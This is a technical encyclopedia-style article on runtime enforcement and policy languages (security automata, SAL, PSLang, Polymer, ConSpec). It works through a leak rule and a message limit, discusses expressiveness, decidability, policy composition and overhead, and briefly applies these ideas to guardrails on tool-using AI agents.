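# Imperative and declarative policy languages for runtime enforcement

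## Runtime enforcement and the automaton behind a policy

Runtime enforcement is a computer security technique for controlling a program that nobody has proved harmless. Software called a monitor checks each relevant action of the program just before it takes effect and stops any action that breaks a rule. Operating systems do this when they refuse a program access to a file, and firewalls do it when they drop a network packet. Since the late 1990s, researchers have designed a series of languages for writing these rules. Some are close to ordinary programming languages, while others allow only a narrow notation in which every rule amounts to a state machine.

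The early work dealt with mobile code, such as Java programs that a browser downloads from strangers. The same problem has come back with AI agents, language models that act through software tools for sending e-mail, moving money or editing files. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, treats the guardrail on such an agent as a gate that decides whether an irreversible tool call may go through, and builds on the theory of program monitors to work out what the gate can guarantee. Checking each call on its own is rarely enough. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent got the payee's details in an earlier step.

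An *event* is an action of the monitored program that is visible to the policy, such as a method call or an agent's tool call. A *run* is the sequence of events that one execution produces. A *policy* defines which runs are acceptable, and the *monitor* checks each event against the policy during execution. The standard example in this literature is a policy that prevents leaks by forbidding a program to send a message after it has read a private file. Reading and sending are each harmless alone, so whether a run is acceptable depends on their order.

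Much depends on the choice of events. Schneider warns in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which set the terms for most later work, that the rule captures its informal purpose only if "send" covers every way of sending, including ways buried deep in the system. An agent that can fill in web forms as well as write e-mail has two ways to send. The rule is also stricter than its purpose requires, since it blocks messages that contain nothing from the file. Schneider's account explains why designers accept this. Whether information flows from a file to a message depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and a monitor that sees only one run cannot check this. It therefore enforces a stricter rule that it can check.

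The leak rule is a *safety property*, meaning that every run that violates the policy reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. For the leak rule, that point is the first message after the first private read. A rule that every payment must eventually get a confirmation is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive after any finite number of events. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only observe a run and halt it enforces only safety properties.

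### The policy as a state machine

To enforce the leak rule, a monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a private file yet. A *security automaton* makes that memory explicit. The version in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, consists of a set of states *Q*, a start state *q*₀ in *Q*, and a partial function δ that takes an event and a state and gives the next state. Because δ is partial, it may have no value for the current event and state, in which case the event violates the policy and the monitor terminates the program.

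For the leak rule there are two states, `start` and `hasRead`:

| Current state | Read a private file | Send a message | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | go to `hasRead` | stay in `start` | stay in `start` |
| `hasRead` | stay in `hasRead` | no transition: violation | stay in `hasRead` |

On the run *send, read, read*, the automaton begins in `start`, stays there on the send, moves to `hasRead` on the first read and stays there on the second. Every event has a transition, so the run is acceptable. On the run *send, read, send*, the first two events again lead to `hasRead`, but δ(*send*, `hasRead`) is undefined, so the monitor halts the program before it sends the second message. The two send events may be identical in every detail, but the automaton allows the first and rejects the second because it is in a different state when each occurs.

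Unlike a textbook finite automaton, a security automaton has no accepting states. Fredrikson explains in *Lecture Notes on Security Automata & Instrumentation* that a run is acceptable as long as the automaton can move. Equivalently, one can picture a hidden error state that collects all the missing transitions.

Schneider's original definition is slightly wider. It allows several start states, and its transition function gives a set of possible next states, so the automaton keeps a set of current states and rejects the run when that set becomes empty. This is a convenience, since any such automaton can be converted into one that is in a single state at a time. Neither definition limits the automaton to finitely many states, and some safety properties need infinitely many. For example, to enforce a policy that a variable must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values, the monitor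 must store a total that may grow without limit. Schneider did not expect practical policies to need large amounts of storage, and noted that the mechanisms in use at the time needed little.

Schneider also gave a second notation for automata, which most later languages follow in some form. Variables replace the named states, and each transition becomes a *guard*, a condition on the current event and the variables, paired with an *update* that changes the variables when the guard holds. The leak rule needs only one variable, with the values 0 and 1. The notation helps when the state has structure, as in Schneider's example of an access-control policy whose state is a table of who holds which rights to which objects. Writing out every possible table as a separate state would be impractical.

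### Adding a limit on messages

Suppose the same program may also send at most ten messages per run. An automaton for this rule needs eleven states, one for each number of messages sent, from zero to ten. Each send moves it to the next state, and the last state has no transition for a send. Hamlen and Jones similarly note in *Aspect-Oriented In-lined Reference Monitors* (2008) that a limit of 1000 reads takes 1001 states.

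To enforce both rules, the monitor must reject a run as soon as either automaton would. The direct construction is the product automaton, in which each state is a pair. One state in the pair records whether the program has read a private file, and the other records how many messages it has sent. The product has 2 × 11 = 22 states, and it can move on an event only if both original automata can.

Many of these 22 states are redundant. Two states are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are acceptable from both. Once the program has read a private file, it may never send again, so the number of messages it sent earlier no longer matters, and the eleven `hasRead` states merge into one, leaving 12 states in total. One more merge is possible, because a program that has sent its ten messages without reading a private file may also do anything except send. The smallest automaton therefore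 has 11 states, or 12 if one counts the error state, as textbook minimization usually does. The 12-state version without an error state is still more convenient for people because it distinguishes two reasons for refusing a message.

Raising the limit to 1000 increases the product to 2002 states, of which 1002 remain after the `hasRead` states merge. In guard-and-update notation, the same change alters one number. The length of a policy is therefore a poor guide to the size of its automaton.

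### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can run apart from the program, as an operating system kernel does. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper describe two drawbacks of this arrangement in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*. Each relevant event forces a switch of control from the program to the monitor and back, which takes time. The policy can also cover only events that trigger a switch, so a kernel that intercepts only system calls cannot enforce a rule about how one part of an e-mail program interacts with another.

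The alternative is *inlining*, in which a tool called a *rewriter* modifies the program so that it contains its own monitor. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, built two rewriters, one for Intel x86 code and one for Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. In principle, the rewriter places a copy of the whole automaton before every instruction. It then works out which conditions the instruction already settles, deletes the transitions that cannot apply, and compiles what remains. For the leak rule on Java, this leaves only code before each file read that sets a new variable to 1, and code before each send that halts the program unless the variable is still 0.

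A monitor must be able to prevent the next event, wherever it sits. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time. The program must also be unable to corrupt the monitor's state or jump around its checks. This is a serious concern with inlining, which puts the monitor's variable inside untrusted code. On Java, Erlingsson and Schneider relied on the type system to keep the program from accessing that variable. On x86, they had the rewriter add a memory-protection policy to every policy it enforced. Enforcement is easier for an AI agent that can affect the outside world only through tool calls, because the check can sit at the tool interface without any rewriting.

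The *trusted base* is all the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Schneider and colleagues restate an old principle that assurance is greatest when the enforcement mechanism is small and simple, and they contrast such a mechanism with Windows 2000, which ran to millions of lines. The trusted base of the Java version of SASI included a policy parser and a simplifier of about 1600 lines each and a policy compiler of about 1000 lines. It also included an assembler and a disassembler, which Erlingsson and Schneider count as part of any Java system anyway. It did not include the Java compiler, because the rewriter worked on bytecode. Several rival tools let policy authors write partly in Java, so they didn't need a new language, but Erlingsson and Schneider observed that this added the Java compiler to the trusted base. This is one disadvantage of writing policies as code, though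 a small one for anyone who trusts the compiler.

### How a rule is stated and how much it can compute

Discussions of policy languages often run together two distinctions that are better kept apart.

Policy languages differ in how an author states a rule. An *imperative* policy lists steps for the monitor to carry out, such as setting a flag on a private read and halting before a send if the flag is set. A *declarative* policy describes the acceptable runs, as the transition table above does, and leaves the checking steps to a tool. Hamlen and Jones wanted their language SPoX to be purely declarative so that the rewriter could choose the checks with the least overhead and a separate verifier could examine the rewritten program. The verifier can do this because the program either satisfies the policy or does not. In the imperative approach, they objected to *advice*, code that a policy author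 supplies for insertion at matching events, because authors find it hard to reason about what such code will do once a tool has woven it into a large program.

The other distinction concerns how much a policy can compute. A finite-state policy has a fixed, finite set of states and no other memory. At the other extreme, Turing-complete languages such as Java and Python can express any computation that a computer could perform given enough time and memory. Every real machine has finite memory and so is technically finite-state too, but this is of little practical help because even one megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,388,608 possible contents, far too many for any tool to go through one at a time.

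The confusion arises because style and computational power coincide in the best-known languages. PSLang and Polymer, whose policies contain general program code, are imperative and Turing-complete, while SAL, the notation of the SASI tools, is a declarative list of finitely many states. But the flag version of the leak rule is imperative and has two states, and Prolog, a general-purpose language whose programs consist of logical rules, is declarative and Turing-complete. SPoX falls in between, since it can attach a variable to every object a program creates, so its automata may have infinitely many states. Infinitely many states are not enough to make a language Turing-complete, because a counter that only goes up has infinitely many and can compute almost nothing.

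How much a policy can compute limits what a tool can find out about it in advance. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. The best-known undecidable question is the *halting problem*: given a program and an input, will the program eventually stop? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* presents the popular proof. Suppose a program H could solve this problem. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

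The same difficulty applies to policies. Suppose a policy runs one step of some arbitrary program at each event and forbids all messages once that program has finished. Deciding whether this policy can ever block a message requires deciding whether the program halts, which no tool can do for every program. For the 12-state automaton, a tool only has to check 12 states. Some policies written as code are still easy to understand, such as the flag version of the leak rule, but no method can answer this question for every policy the language can express.

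Policy authors still have good reasons to want more than a list of states. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must keep its total transfers to each recipient under a daily cap, without knowing in advance how many recipients there will be. A few lines of ordinary code would handle this rule and other awkward ones. What do authors gain and lose when a policy may contain arbitrary code?

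## From a list of states to policy code: SAL, PSLang and Polymer

Erlingsson and Schneider wrote the policies for their 1999 SASI tools in SAL, the Security Automaton Language, which was little more than a list of states. Their paper on the tools called SAL awkward for real policies, and they soon replaced it with PSLang, which attached program code to events. Polymer, which followed in 2004, makes each policy a Java class.

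### SAL: states, transitions and macros

A SAL policy consists of macros, which are named abbreviations for conditions, followed by a finite list of states. Each state has a list of transitions, each with a condition and the name of the next state. Conditions combine constants, variables, C-style operators and a fixed set of functions that describe the instruction about to run. In the Java version, these functions return information such as the kind of instruction, its operands and the name of the method it calls. The tool replaces every macro with its definition before it does anything else, so a macro cannot refer to itself. Since conditions contain no loops either, nothing in the SAL text itself can run forever.

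This is Erlingsson and Schneider's SAL policy for the leak rule, with new comments:

```
/* the next instruction calls the named method */
MethodCall(name) ::= op=="invokevirtual" && param[1]==name;

/* a read from a file */
FileRead() ::= MethodCall("java/io/FileInputStream/read()I");

/* a message sent over the network */
Send() ::= MethodCall("java/net/SocketOutputStream/write(I)V");

start ::=            /* nothing read so far */
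    !FileRead() -> start
    FileRead()  -> hasRead
;
hasRead ::=          /* at least one read so far */
    !Send() -> hasRead
;
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `invokevirtual` is the bytecode instruction that calls a method on an object. The two states match the earlier transition table, and `hasRead` again has no transition for a send.

This version treats every file as private. It is also too narrow for real use because it covers only the methods that read and send a single byte, and Java has other methods for longer blocks of data. A program could use those to leak a file without leaving the `start` state. Fixing this requires more macros but no change to the two states.

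The limit of ten messages is harder to express. A SAL transition can change only the current state, so a policy can't keep a counter. The policy author has to write out all 12 states of the combined policy, 11 of which are nearly identical.

The largest policy that Erlingsson and Schneider report reproduces the SecurityManager of Java 1.1, the component that decides whether a program may open a file or make a network connection. It takes about four pages of SAL and covers three of Java's standard packages. Their rewriter inserted checks at exactly the points where Sun's libraries made them, and small benchmarks showed no statistical difference in overhead. The SAL version was easier to change, because a policy author could add a check at a new point by editing the automaton, whereas Sun had to issue a new release of Java. The rewriter could also leave out checks that were bound to succeed,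 for example in trusted components, and Erlingsson and Schneider estimated from another group's benchmarks that this might make some programs up to four times as fast.

These four pages are weaker evidence for SAL than they seem. To match Sun's behavior, the policy called the same Java functions that the SecurityManager used for its decisions, so the automaton determined when a check took place but not its result. A tool that analyzed only the SAL text could show that a check precedes every file opening, but not which files the program may open.

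SAL's generality also made enforcement slower on Intel processors. A memory-protection policy written in SAL made three test programs take 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as the originals, compared with 1.3 to 2.4 times for MiSFIT, a tool built for that one policy.

### Why its designers gave up SAL

Erlingsson and Schneider concluded that neither version of SASI could become a practical tool. Their main complaint about SAL was that it represents everything relevant in a program's past as one unstructured current state. They gave the example of a policy that requires the same character string to appear in each of a series of operations. SAL cannot store a string in a state, so the policy writer has to encode each possible string.

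Suppose, for example, that a program may choose any recipient for its first message but must send all later messages to the same one. The automaton needs a start state and a separate state for each possible first recipient. A contact list of 50 people requires 51 states, which is tedious but possible. If a recipient's name may be any ten lowercase letters, the automaton needs about 141 trillion states (26^10, plus the start state). A language with string variables can express the same policy by storing the first recipient in one variable and comparing each later recipient with it.

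Hussein, Meredith and Roşu (2012), in *Security-Policy Monitoring and Enforcement with JavaMOP*, raise the same objection with the *Chinese Wall* policy, a standard rule for consultants. An analyst who has seen one company's confidential data may not see the data of its competitors. They point out that someone writing this policy in SAL would have to fix the set of companies and files in advance. Even then, the number of states grows quickly. With ten industries of four companies each, an analyst has five possible states per industry, having either seen nothing or become tied to one of the four companies. This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, states in total.

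The other difficulty was SASI's choice of events. A monitor that checks every machine instruction can in principle enforce very fine-grained rules, but x86 code does not represent functions explicitly. To write a rule about function calls, a policy writer had to describe the instruction sequences that usually make up a call, in effect putting a small disassembler into each policy. Erlingsson and Schneider found this error-prone. They decided to concentrate on Java bytecode, which keeps the names of classes and methods.

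To solve the problem with strings, they proposed letting the monitor's state contain typed variables. This is a smaller change than moving to general program code. The string example needs only string variables, comparisons and assignments, which a language can have without loops or calls to arbitrary methods. The Chinese Wall policy needs somewhat more, because the monitor must store a collection whose size isn't known in advance. SAL's failure is therefore a good argument for adding variables but only a partial argument for allowing arbitrary code, though the next two languages introduced both together.

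### PSLang: variables and code attached to events

PSLang, the Policy Specification Language, came with a Java bytecode rewriter called PoET, the Policy Enforcement Toolkit. The SASI policies in the 1999 paper are written in SAL, although some later papers describe SASI as a PSLang system. Schneider and colleagues assign PSLang to a second generation of tools. They divide the specification of an inlined monitor into three parts. *Security events* are the operations the monitor must check. *Security state* is the information it keeps about earlier events. *Security updates* are code that runs when an event occurs and can change the state, report a violation or block the event.

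In pseudocode with this structure, not PSLang's own syntax, the leak rule and the limit of ten messages look like this:

```
security state:
    boolean hasRead = false
    integer sent    = 0

before the program reads a private file:
    hasRead = true

before the program sends a message:
    if hasRead then halt
    if sent = 10 then halt
    sent = sent + 1
```

The two variables replace the 22 states of the product automaton, so the policy author doesn't have to list them. To add the rule about a single recipient, the policy author declares a string variable, sets it to the recipient of the first message and compares it with the recipient of each later one.

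The policy has also become a sequence of steps whose order matters. If the line that increases `sent` came before the line that compares it with 10, the code would still be valid, but the monitor would halt the program at its tenth message instead of its eleventh. A SAL author can make a similar mistake by leaving out a state, but in SAL the limit is visible as the length of the list of states.

PSLang variables need not be global. Hussein and colleagues explain that a policy can add a variable to one of the program's classes, so that each object of that class has its own copy. This suits rules such as Ray's daily cap on transfers to each recipient. If the program represents recipients as objects, each can hold its own running total. The technique becomes clumsy when the state depends on a combination of objects. Hussein and colleagues discuss a bank's rule that no employee may perform more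 than one kind of task, such as rating and approving, on the same loan. Enforcing it requires state for each pair of employee and loan, and they say that PoET needs complicated data structures for policies with more than one such parameter.

*IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) uses inlined monitors to enforce stack inspection, one of Java's own security mechanisms. Before a method does something sensitive, the Java virtual machine, the software that runs bytecode, examines the chain of unfinished method calls that led to it. Every caller in the chain needs the right permission, unless a trusted method further down has explicitly taken responsibility for the request. The chain can grow to any length, and each return removes its last link, so a fixed list of states cannot record it. Erlingsson and Schneider formulated this policy in two ways and generated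 a monitor from each. One monitor was about as fast as the mechanism inside the virtual machine, which is harder to change.

In *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, a thesis on Polymer, Ligatti (2006) classes PSLang among the languages for arbitrary imperative policies. The designers of ConSpec later objected to that freedom because no algorithm can compare two arbitrary programs. Combining policies is a more immediate difficulty. Erlingsson's 2003 thesis let authors spread a policy over several files and specified that effects occur in the order in which they appear in the combined text. In *A Language and System for Composing Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2004) agreed that this rule removes any ambiguity but found it too inflexible. It determines which code runs first, but gives an author no way to specify that one policy should override another, or that a policy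 should update its variables only if the event goes ahead.

### Polymer: a policy that returns suggestions

Bauer and colleagues built Polymer as a small extension of Java, partly so that Java programmers would have little to learn and would make fewer mistakes. They also feared that any difference in meaning between a policy language and the language of the monitored program could become a security hole. The design has a drawback that Erlingsson and Schneider had already pointed out for such designs, which is a larger trusted base. Polymer's compiler translates each policy into plain Java and then runs a Java compiler on it.

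The rewriter does not insert the policy itself into the program. It inserts calls to a *policy manager*, in every method that an engineer has listed as relevant to security. When the program is about to execute such a method, the manager puts the method's name, its arguments and the object concerned into an `Action` object, Polymer's representation of an event. It passes this object to the policy's `query` method, which returns a *suggestion*. In the final version of the language, as Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, define it, there are six:

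| Suggestion | What happens if the manager follows it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The event goes ahead, and the policy hears nothing more about it |
| OK | The event goes ahead, and the policy can update its variables |
| Insert | Some other code runs first, and then the manager calls `query` again for the same event |
| Replace | The event does not happen, and the program receives a return value chosen by the policy |
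| Exception | The event does not happen, and the program receives an error that it can catch before continuing |
| Halt | The program stops before the event |

A security automaton can only let an event go ahead or halt the program. The other responses correspond to *edit automata*, a model of monitors that can also insert and suppress events. The 2004 version of Polymer had only four suggestions and lacked Irrelevant and Replace. Bauer and colleagues needed Replace for policies such as one that marks suspicious e-mail by returning the subject line with "SPAM:" in front when the program asks for it.

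A variant of the leak rule in the 2004 report illustrates the Insert suggestion. This policy allows network connections after the program has opened a file, but displays a warning before the first one. At that first connection, `query` suggests inserting a call that shows the warning. Once the warning has appeared, the policy records this in a variable. The manager then calls `query` again for the same connection, which now returns OK.

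Besides `query`, a policy may define two methods for keeping records. The manager calls `accept` just before it follows any suggestion other than Irrelevant. After an event or an inserted action has run, it calls `result`, which receives the return value and learns whether an error occurred. A Polymer class for the leak rule with its message limit could look like this:

```java
public class LeakRule extends Policy {
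  private boolean hasRead = false;
  private int sent = 0;

  public Sug query(Action a) {
    aswitch(a) {
      case <abs * ReadPrivateFile(..)>:
        return new OKSug(this, a);
      case <abs * SendMessage(..)>:
        if (hasRead || sent == 10)
          return new HaltSug(this, a);
        return new OKSug(this, a);
    }
    return new IrrSug(this, a);
  }

  public void accept(Sug s) {
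    if (!s.isOK()) return;
    aswitch(s.getTrigger()) {
      case <abs * ReadPrivateFile(..)>: hasRead = true; return;
      case <abs * SendMessage(..)>:     sent++;         return;
    }
  }
}
```

The `aswitch` statement chooses a branch according to the event. On the run *send, read, send*, `hasRead` is false and `sent` is 0 at the first call to `query`, so `query` suggests OK. The manager calls `accept`, which raises `sent` to 1, and the message goes out. `query` also suggests OK for the read, and `accept` sets `hasRead` to true before the program receives any data. At the second send, `hasRead` is true, so `query` suggests Halt. The manager calls `accept` again, which does nothing here but could notify the user, and then stops the program.

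Setting `hasRead` in `result` instead would be a mistake. That method runs only after the read has finished, so another thread of the program might send the data before the variable changed. A read that failed partway through would also need careful treatment, because the program might already have received part of the file. The version above may sometimes be too strict, since a read that returns nothing still blocks all later messages, but for a rule against leaks this is safer than being too lenient.

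The keyword `abs` marks an *abstract action*, which groups several Java methods under one name. Ligatti's abstract action for fetching mail covers ten methods and converts some of their differing results into a common form. The SAL example needed a separate macro for each way of reading a file, but an abstract action can cover them all, and an author can reuse it in many policies. An abstract action can also inspect the arguments of a call. Bauer and colleagues mention one that matches the opening of any file outside the folder for temporary files, and `ReadPrivateFile` could work similarly. However, these tests are also ordinary Java code, and a reader who wants to know what `LeakRule` forbids has to read the definitions of both abstract actions as well as the class.

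General code also lets an author make up for features the language lacks. Polymer has no built-in way to keep separate state for each user or recipient. Hussein and colleagues note that a policy can do this with its own data structures, but they consider it error-prone. For Ray's daily cap, the author could keep a table of recipients and totals, add the new amount to the old total and compare the sum with the cap. An ordinary Java integer that grows past 2,147,483,647 wraps around to a negative number. Unless the author guards against this, a large enough transfer would make the sum negative and pass the check.

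### Why query methods must have no effects

An *effect* is anything a method does besides returning a value, such as changing a variable or printing a message. In Polymer, `query` must be free of effects because its result is only a suggestion, which another policy may overrule.

Ligatti illustrates the problem with two policies that react to the same event. One prints an error message and halts the program, while the other prints an acceptance message and lets the program continue. If both must hold, the program should halt. But if each policy prints its message while making its decision, the user also sees the acceptance message. In Polymer, the messages belong in `accept`, and only the policy whose suggestion prevails prints one.

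The damage is greater when the effect is a change to the monitor's state. Polymer policies can be joined with *combinators*, which are policies that query other policies and merge their suggestions. The most common combinator is conjunction, which enforces two policies together. It first follows any suggestion to insert code, and otherwise follows the most severe suggestion, Halt being the most severe of all. Suppose that `LeakRule` increased `sent` inside `query`, and that it was joined to a policy that inserts a confirmation box before each message. The manager would query both policies before the box appeared and again afterward, so each message would count twice. The program would halt at its sixth message although the limit is ten. If `LeakRule` increases `sent` inside `accept` instead, each message counts once, because its `accept` runs only when the manager follows its OK.

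The rule is a programming convention. In the formal model of the language, a query function takes an action and returns a suggestion, but its type does not rule out changes to memory. Ligatti mentions earlier work in which the same group used a fixed set of combinators and could check in advance that the effects of combined policies would not conflict. Polymer lets policy authors write any combinator but lacks that check.

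Combining policies can still be unsafe when `query` has no effects, as a policy in Ligatti's thesis shows. On its own, the policy successfully makes the user confirm before the program creates a file of a dangerous type, such as `.exe`. Its `query` method inserts a dialog box. If the user agrees, `result` sets a variable called `noAsk` to true, the second query returns OK, and `accept` sets `noAsk` back to false.

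Now suppose an author uses the thesis's conjunction to join the confirmation policy to one that throws an exception whenever the program writes to a system folder. The program tries to create `setup.exe` in that folder. Insertions come first, so the user sees the dialog box and agrees. On the second query, the confirmation policy suggests OK and the folder policy suggests an exception, which wins because it is more severe. The conjunction therefore calls `accept` only on the folder policy. The confirmation policy clears `noAsk` only if the manager follows its next suggestion, so `noAsk` stays true. The next time the program creates an `.exe` file, in a folder where the other policy has no objection, the confirmation policy allows it without a dialog box. A malicious program could exploit this. The failure occurs even though each policy behaves correctly alone and no `query` method in the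 example has an effect.

A policy that can insert events may trigger itself. Polymer monitors security-relevant methods even when a policy calls them, so that a malicious program cannot use a policy to do forbidden things. A policy that responds to an event by inserting the same event will therefore keep responding to its own insertions, and the program will never continue. Bauer and colleagues supply a combinator that prevents such loops by hiding chosen events from a policy. SAL does not need one because its policies cannot insert events.

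### Securing an e-mail client, and what the checks cost

To test Polymer on a realistic task, Bauer and colleagues wrote a policy for e-mail programs and tried it on a client called Pooka. The policy is about 1,800 lines long, compared with roughly 50,000 for Pooka. The researchers did not have to inspect or change Pooka's source code.

The generic part of the policy prevents the program from misusing system calls or Java features that could bypass the monitor, and warns the user when memory is nearly exhausted. The rest deals with mail. If the client carries a valid cryptographic signature, the policy mostly logs its actions. An unsigned client may connect only to mail services and, if the user confirms, to the web. Before a message goes out, the user must confirm the recipients in a window, in case the client is secretly sending mail in the user's name. The policy also sends a backup copy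 of each message to a fixed address, labels spam, and displays a warning when the user opens a message with an attachment.

Much of this is impossible in SAL, which has no way to open a window or rewrite a subject line. The case study is therefore good evidence that general code lets a monitor do more, but weaker evidence that the policy is correct. Bauer and colleagues tested the policy extensively, but on only one client, and they report neither a proof nor a count of attacks stopped. A reviewer has far less to read than the whole client, but 1,800 lines is still more than the parser in SASI's trusted base, and every line can affect what the monitor allows.

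Polymer policies can use the full power of Java, but they don't check everything exactly. In the version in Ligatti's thesis, the rule for mail connections checks only the port number, which by convention identifies the type of service, so a program could send something other than mail through a mail port. Ligatti writes that the policy could examine the mail protocols themselves, but only with a lot of engineering effort and extra running time, and he settled for the weaker guarantee.

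Bauer and colleagues measured the overhead on a server with two 2.2 GHz processors. Preparing all 28,742 methods of Java's standard libraries took 107 seconds, but this only has to be done once. Loading one of the program's own classes took 12 milliseconds, twice the usual time. According to the 2004 report, each method that the rewriter had to modify in a class with 100 methods added about 5 milliseconds.

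To measure the overhead during execution, Polymer's developers timed the opening of a network socket. It took 35.74 milliseconds without Polymer, 36.36 with the inserted calls but no events under control, and 38.64 when a policy that allows everything had to approve the call. The total overhead was thus 2.9 milliseconds, or about 8 percent. With the large e-mail policy, they rarely noticed any delay, but they took no precise measurements because the client spends much of its time waiting for the user.

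These results depend heavily on the choice of event. Bauer and colleagues call the base overhead of passing control to Polymer and back, 0.62 milliseconds, very low, which is true for opening a socket. They also point out that opening a file for writing takes only about a millisecond, so the relative overhead would be much higher there. For the leak rule, it could be prohibitive. A program that reads a one-megabyte file one byte at a time makes more than a million calls, and at 0.62 milliseconds each, the monitor would add almost eleven minutes.

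SASI's rewriter, by contrast, put two bytecode instructions before each file read and three before each send. Part of the difference arises because Polymer calls a separate policy manager at every event instead of putting the policy's checks inside the program. Bauer and colleagues knew that inlining the manager might be faster, but they kept it separate so that an administrator could replace a policy while the program was running, for example in response to a newly discovered attack.

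## Restricting the policy language again: ConSpec and SPoX

PSLang and Polymer gave policy authors both variables and general program code. Two later languages kept the variables but removed most of the code. Aktug and Naliuka (2007) reduced PSLang to a small language called ConSpec. A year later, Hamlen and Jones created SPoX from a notation for inserting code into programs, leaving out the code itself.

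### What ConSpec leaves out

Aktug and Naliuka worked on security for mobile phones, where a downloaded application might run up a bill for text messages or send out personal data. They wanted developers to ship each application with a contract describing how it uses sensitive functions, so that the phone could compare the contract with its owner's policy before installing the application. In a short companion paper, also called *ConSpec*, they point out that this comparison would be undecidable in a language as expressive as PSLang.

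Aktug and Naliuka also objected that PSLang's designers never gave an exact method for extracting a security automaton from a policy's text. Each policy is supposed to encode such an automaton, with the variables as states and the updates as transitions, but updates in Java-like code make an extraction method hard to define. Without one, they argued, a policy's meaning is undefined, so nobody can prove that PSLang's rewriter enforces the policy, and users have to trust the rewriter on intuition.

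ConSpec's restrictions follow from these two complaints. A state variable may be a boolean, an integer or a string. Integers start at zero, and every policy file begins by setting the largest integer (`MAXINT`) and the maximum string length (`MAXLEN`). Guards can compare integers and do arithmetic on them, but they can only test whether two strings are equal or whether one begins with the other. Guards have no side effects. Updates are lists of assignments without loops, so they always finish. A policy may have only one clause for each combination of event and *modifier*, the keyword that determines whether the monitor acts before a method call, after it returns or after it throws an exception.

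### The running example in ConSpec

This policy combines the leak rule with the limit of ten messages. The method names are invented.

```
MAXINT 10
MAXLEN 200
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
  bool hasRead = false;
  int  sent = 0;

BEFORE Files.read(string path)
PERFORM
  path.beginsWith("/private/") -> { hasRead = true; }
  ELSE -> { skip; }

BEFORE Mail.send(string recipient, string text)
PERFORM
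  !hasRead && sent < 10 -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

At each event, the monitor checks the guards of the matching clause from top to bottom and performs the update for the first guard that is true. If no guard is true, the automaton has no transition and the monitor terminates the program. `ELSE` covers all remaining cases, and `skip` leaves the state unchanged.

On the run *send, read, send*, the read sets `hasRead` to true. The only guard for the second send is then false, so the program stops before sending the message.

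Without the `ELSE` line, reading any public file would count as a violation. A tester would soon notice that mistake because it stops harmless programs. A missing clause is more dangerous, because ConSpec ignores any method that no clause mentions. If the program can also call `Mail.sendAll`, this policy lets it leak any data. Each clause names a single method with its exact argument types, so the policy author must write a clause for every variant.

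The order of guards matters too. If a line that skipped every path beginning with `/` came first, `hasRead` would never become true.

Aktug and Naliuka's example shows how `AFTER` clauses work. A program that has opened an existing file needs the user's approval before it opens a network connection. When the method that asks the user returns "Yes", an `AFTER` clause sets the variable `permission` to true. The clause for connections sets it back to false, so each approval covers one connection. Polymer's version inserted a warning window. A ConSpec policy can't insert anything, so the program itself has to ask the user, and the policy only checks that it did.

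The published policy has a gap because opening a file does not reset `permission`. A program can get approval before it has read anything, then open a file and use the old approval to connect. One more assignment in the file clause would fix this. The language did not prevent the gap, but it makes the gap easy to find because only three clauses can change the state.

### Scopes

The line `SCOPE Session` applies the policy to each execution separately, so a program could send ten messages, quit, and send ten more after a restart. Under `Multisession`, the policy author can declare `sent` as persistent, and the limit then applies to all executions of the application together. `Global` extends a policy to every application on the device, and `Object` applies it to the lifetime of each object of a given class. PSLang could not distinguish events in the current execution from events in earlier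 ones. Aktug and Naliuka added scopes because case studies of phone applications had found many policies about the whole execution history.

### From text to automaton

The automaton of a ConSpec policy is a tuple (*Q*, *A*, δ, *q*₀), much like the security automata of Bauer, Ligatti and Walker. Each state in *Q* assigns a value to every variable. In the running example, the start state *q*₀ is (`hasRead` = false, `sent` = 0), and the automaton has 22 states, the same number as the product automaton.

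The events in *A* are calls to and returns from the methods named in the clauses. Each event includes the actual arguments and the contents of the program's *heap*, the memory that holds its objects, so a guard can look up a field of an argument, such as the size of a message object. The monitor reads the heap but never changes it.

Take a clause with guards *G*₁ to *G*ₘ and updates *U*₁ to *U*ₘ. For a state *q* and a matching event *a*,

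δ(*a*, *q*) = *U*ⱼ(*a*, *q*), where *j* is the smallest number for which *G*ⱼ(*a*, *q*) is true.

If no guard is true, δ(*a*, *q*) is undefined. Because a policy has at most one clause per event and modifier, no event matches two clauses, so the automaton is deterministic.

A monitor cannot prevent a return that has already happened. Aktug and Naliuka therefore define a run as acceptable if the automaton accepts it, or if it is an accepted run followed by one more return event. This allows a forbidden return only as the last event of a run.

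Because every variable has a bounded range, the automaton always has finitely many states. The single-recipient rule for ten-letter names still needs trillions of them, as it did in SAL, but they exist only in the definition, and the policy author doesn't have to write them out.

Under the formal definition, a call is an event only if each argument is a value of its declared type. If `MAXLEN` applies to arguments as well as to state variables, a call with a 201-character message is not an event, and the automaton ignores it. Aktug and Naliuka do not discuss such calls. A rewriter would have to reject them, or a program could get around the leak rule by writing longer messages.

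Inlining a ConSpec policy is straightforward. The rewriter adds a class that holds the policy's variables and wraps each relevant call in code that tests the guards in order. Because ConSpec is formally defined, the result can be proved correct, a problem Aktug, Dam and Gurov address in *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring*.

The restrictions exclude some rules that PSLang can express. For example, ConSpec cannot express Ray's daily cap on transfers to each recipient, because a ConSpec variable cannot hold a table of recipients. Aktug and Naliuka listed object references and lists as useful additions, but warned that such extensions could make some of the analyses they wanted undecidable.

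### SPoX: patterns without advice

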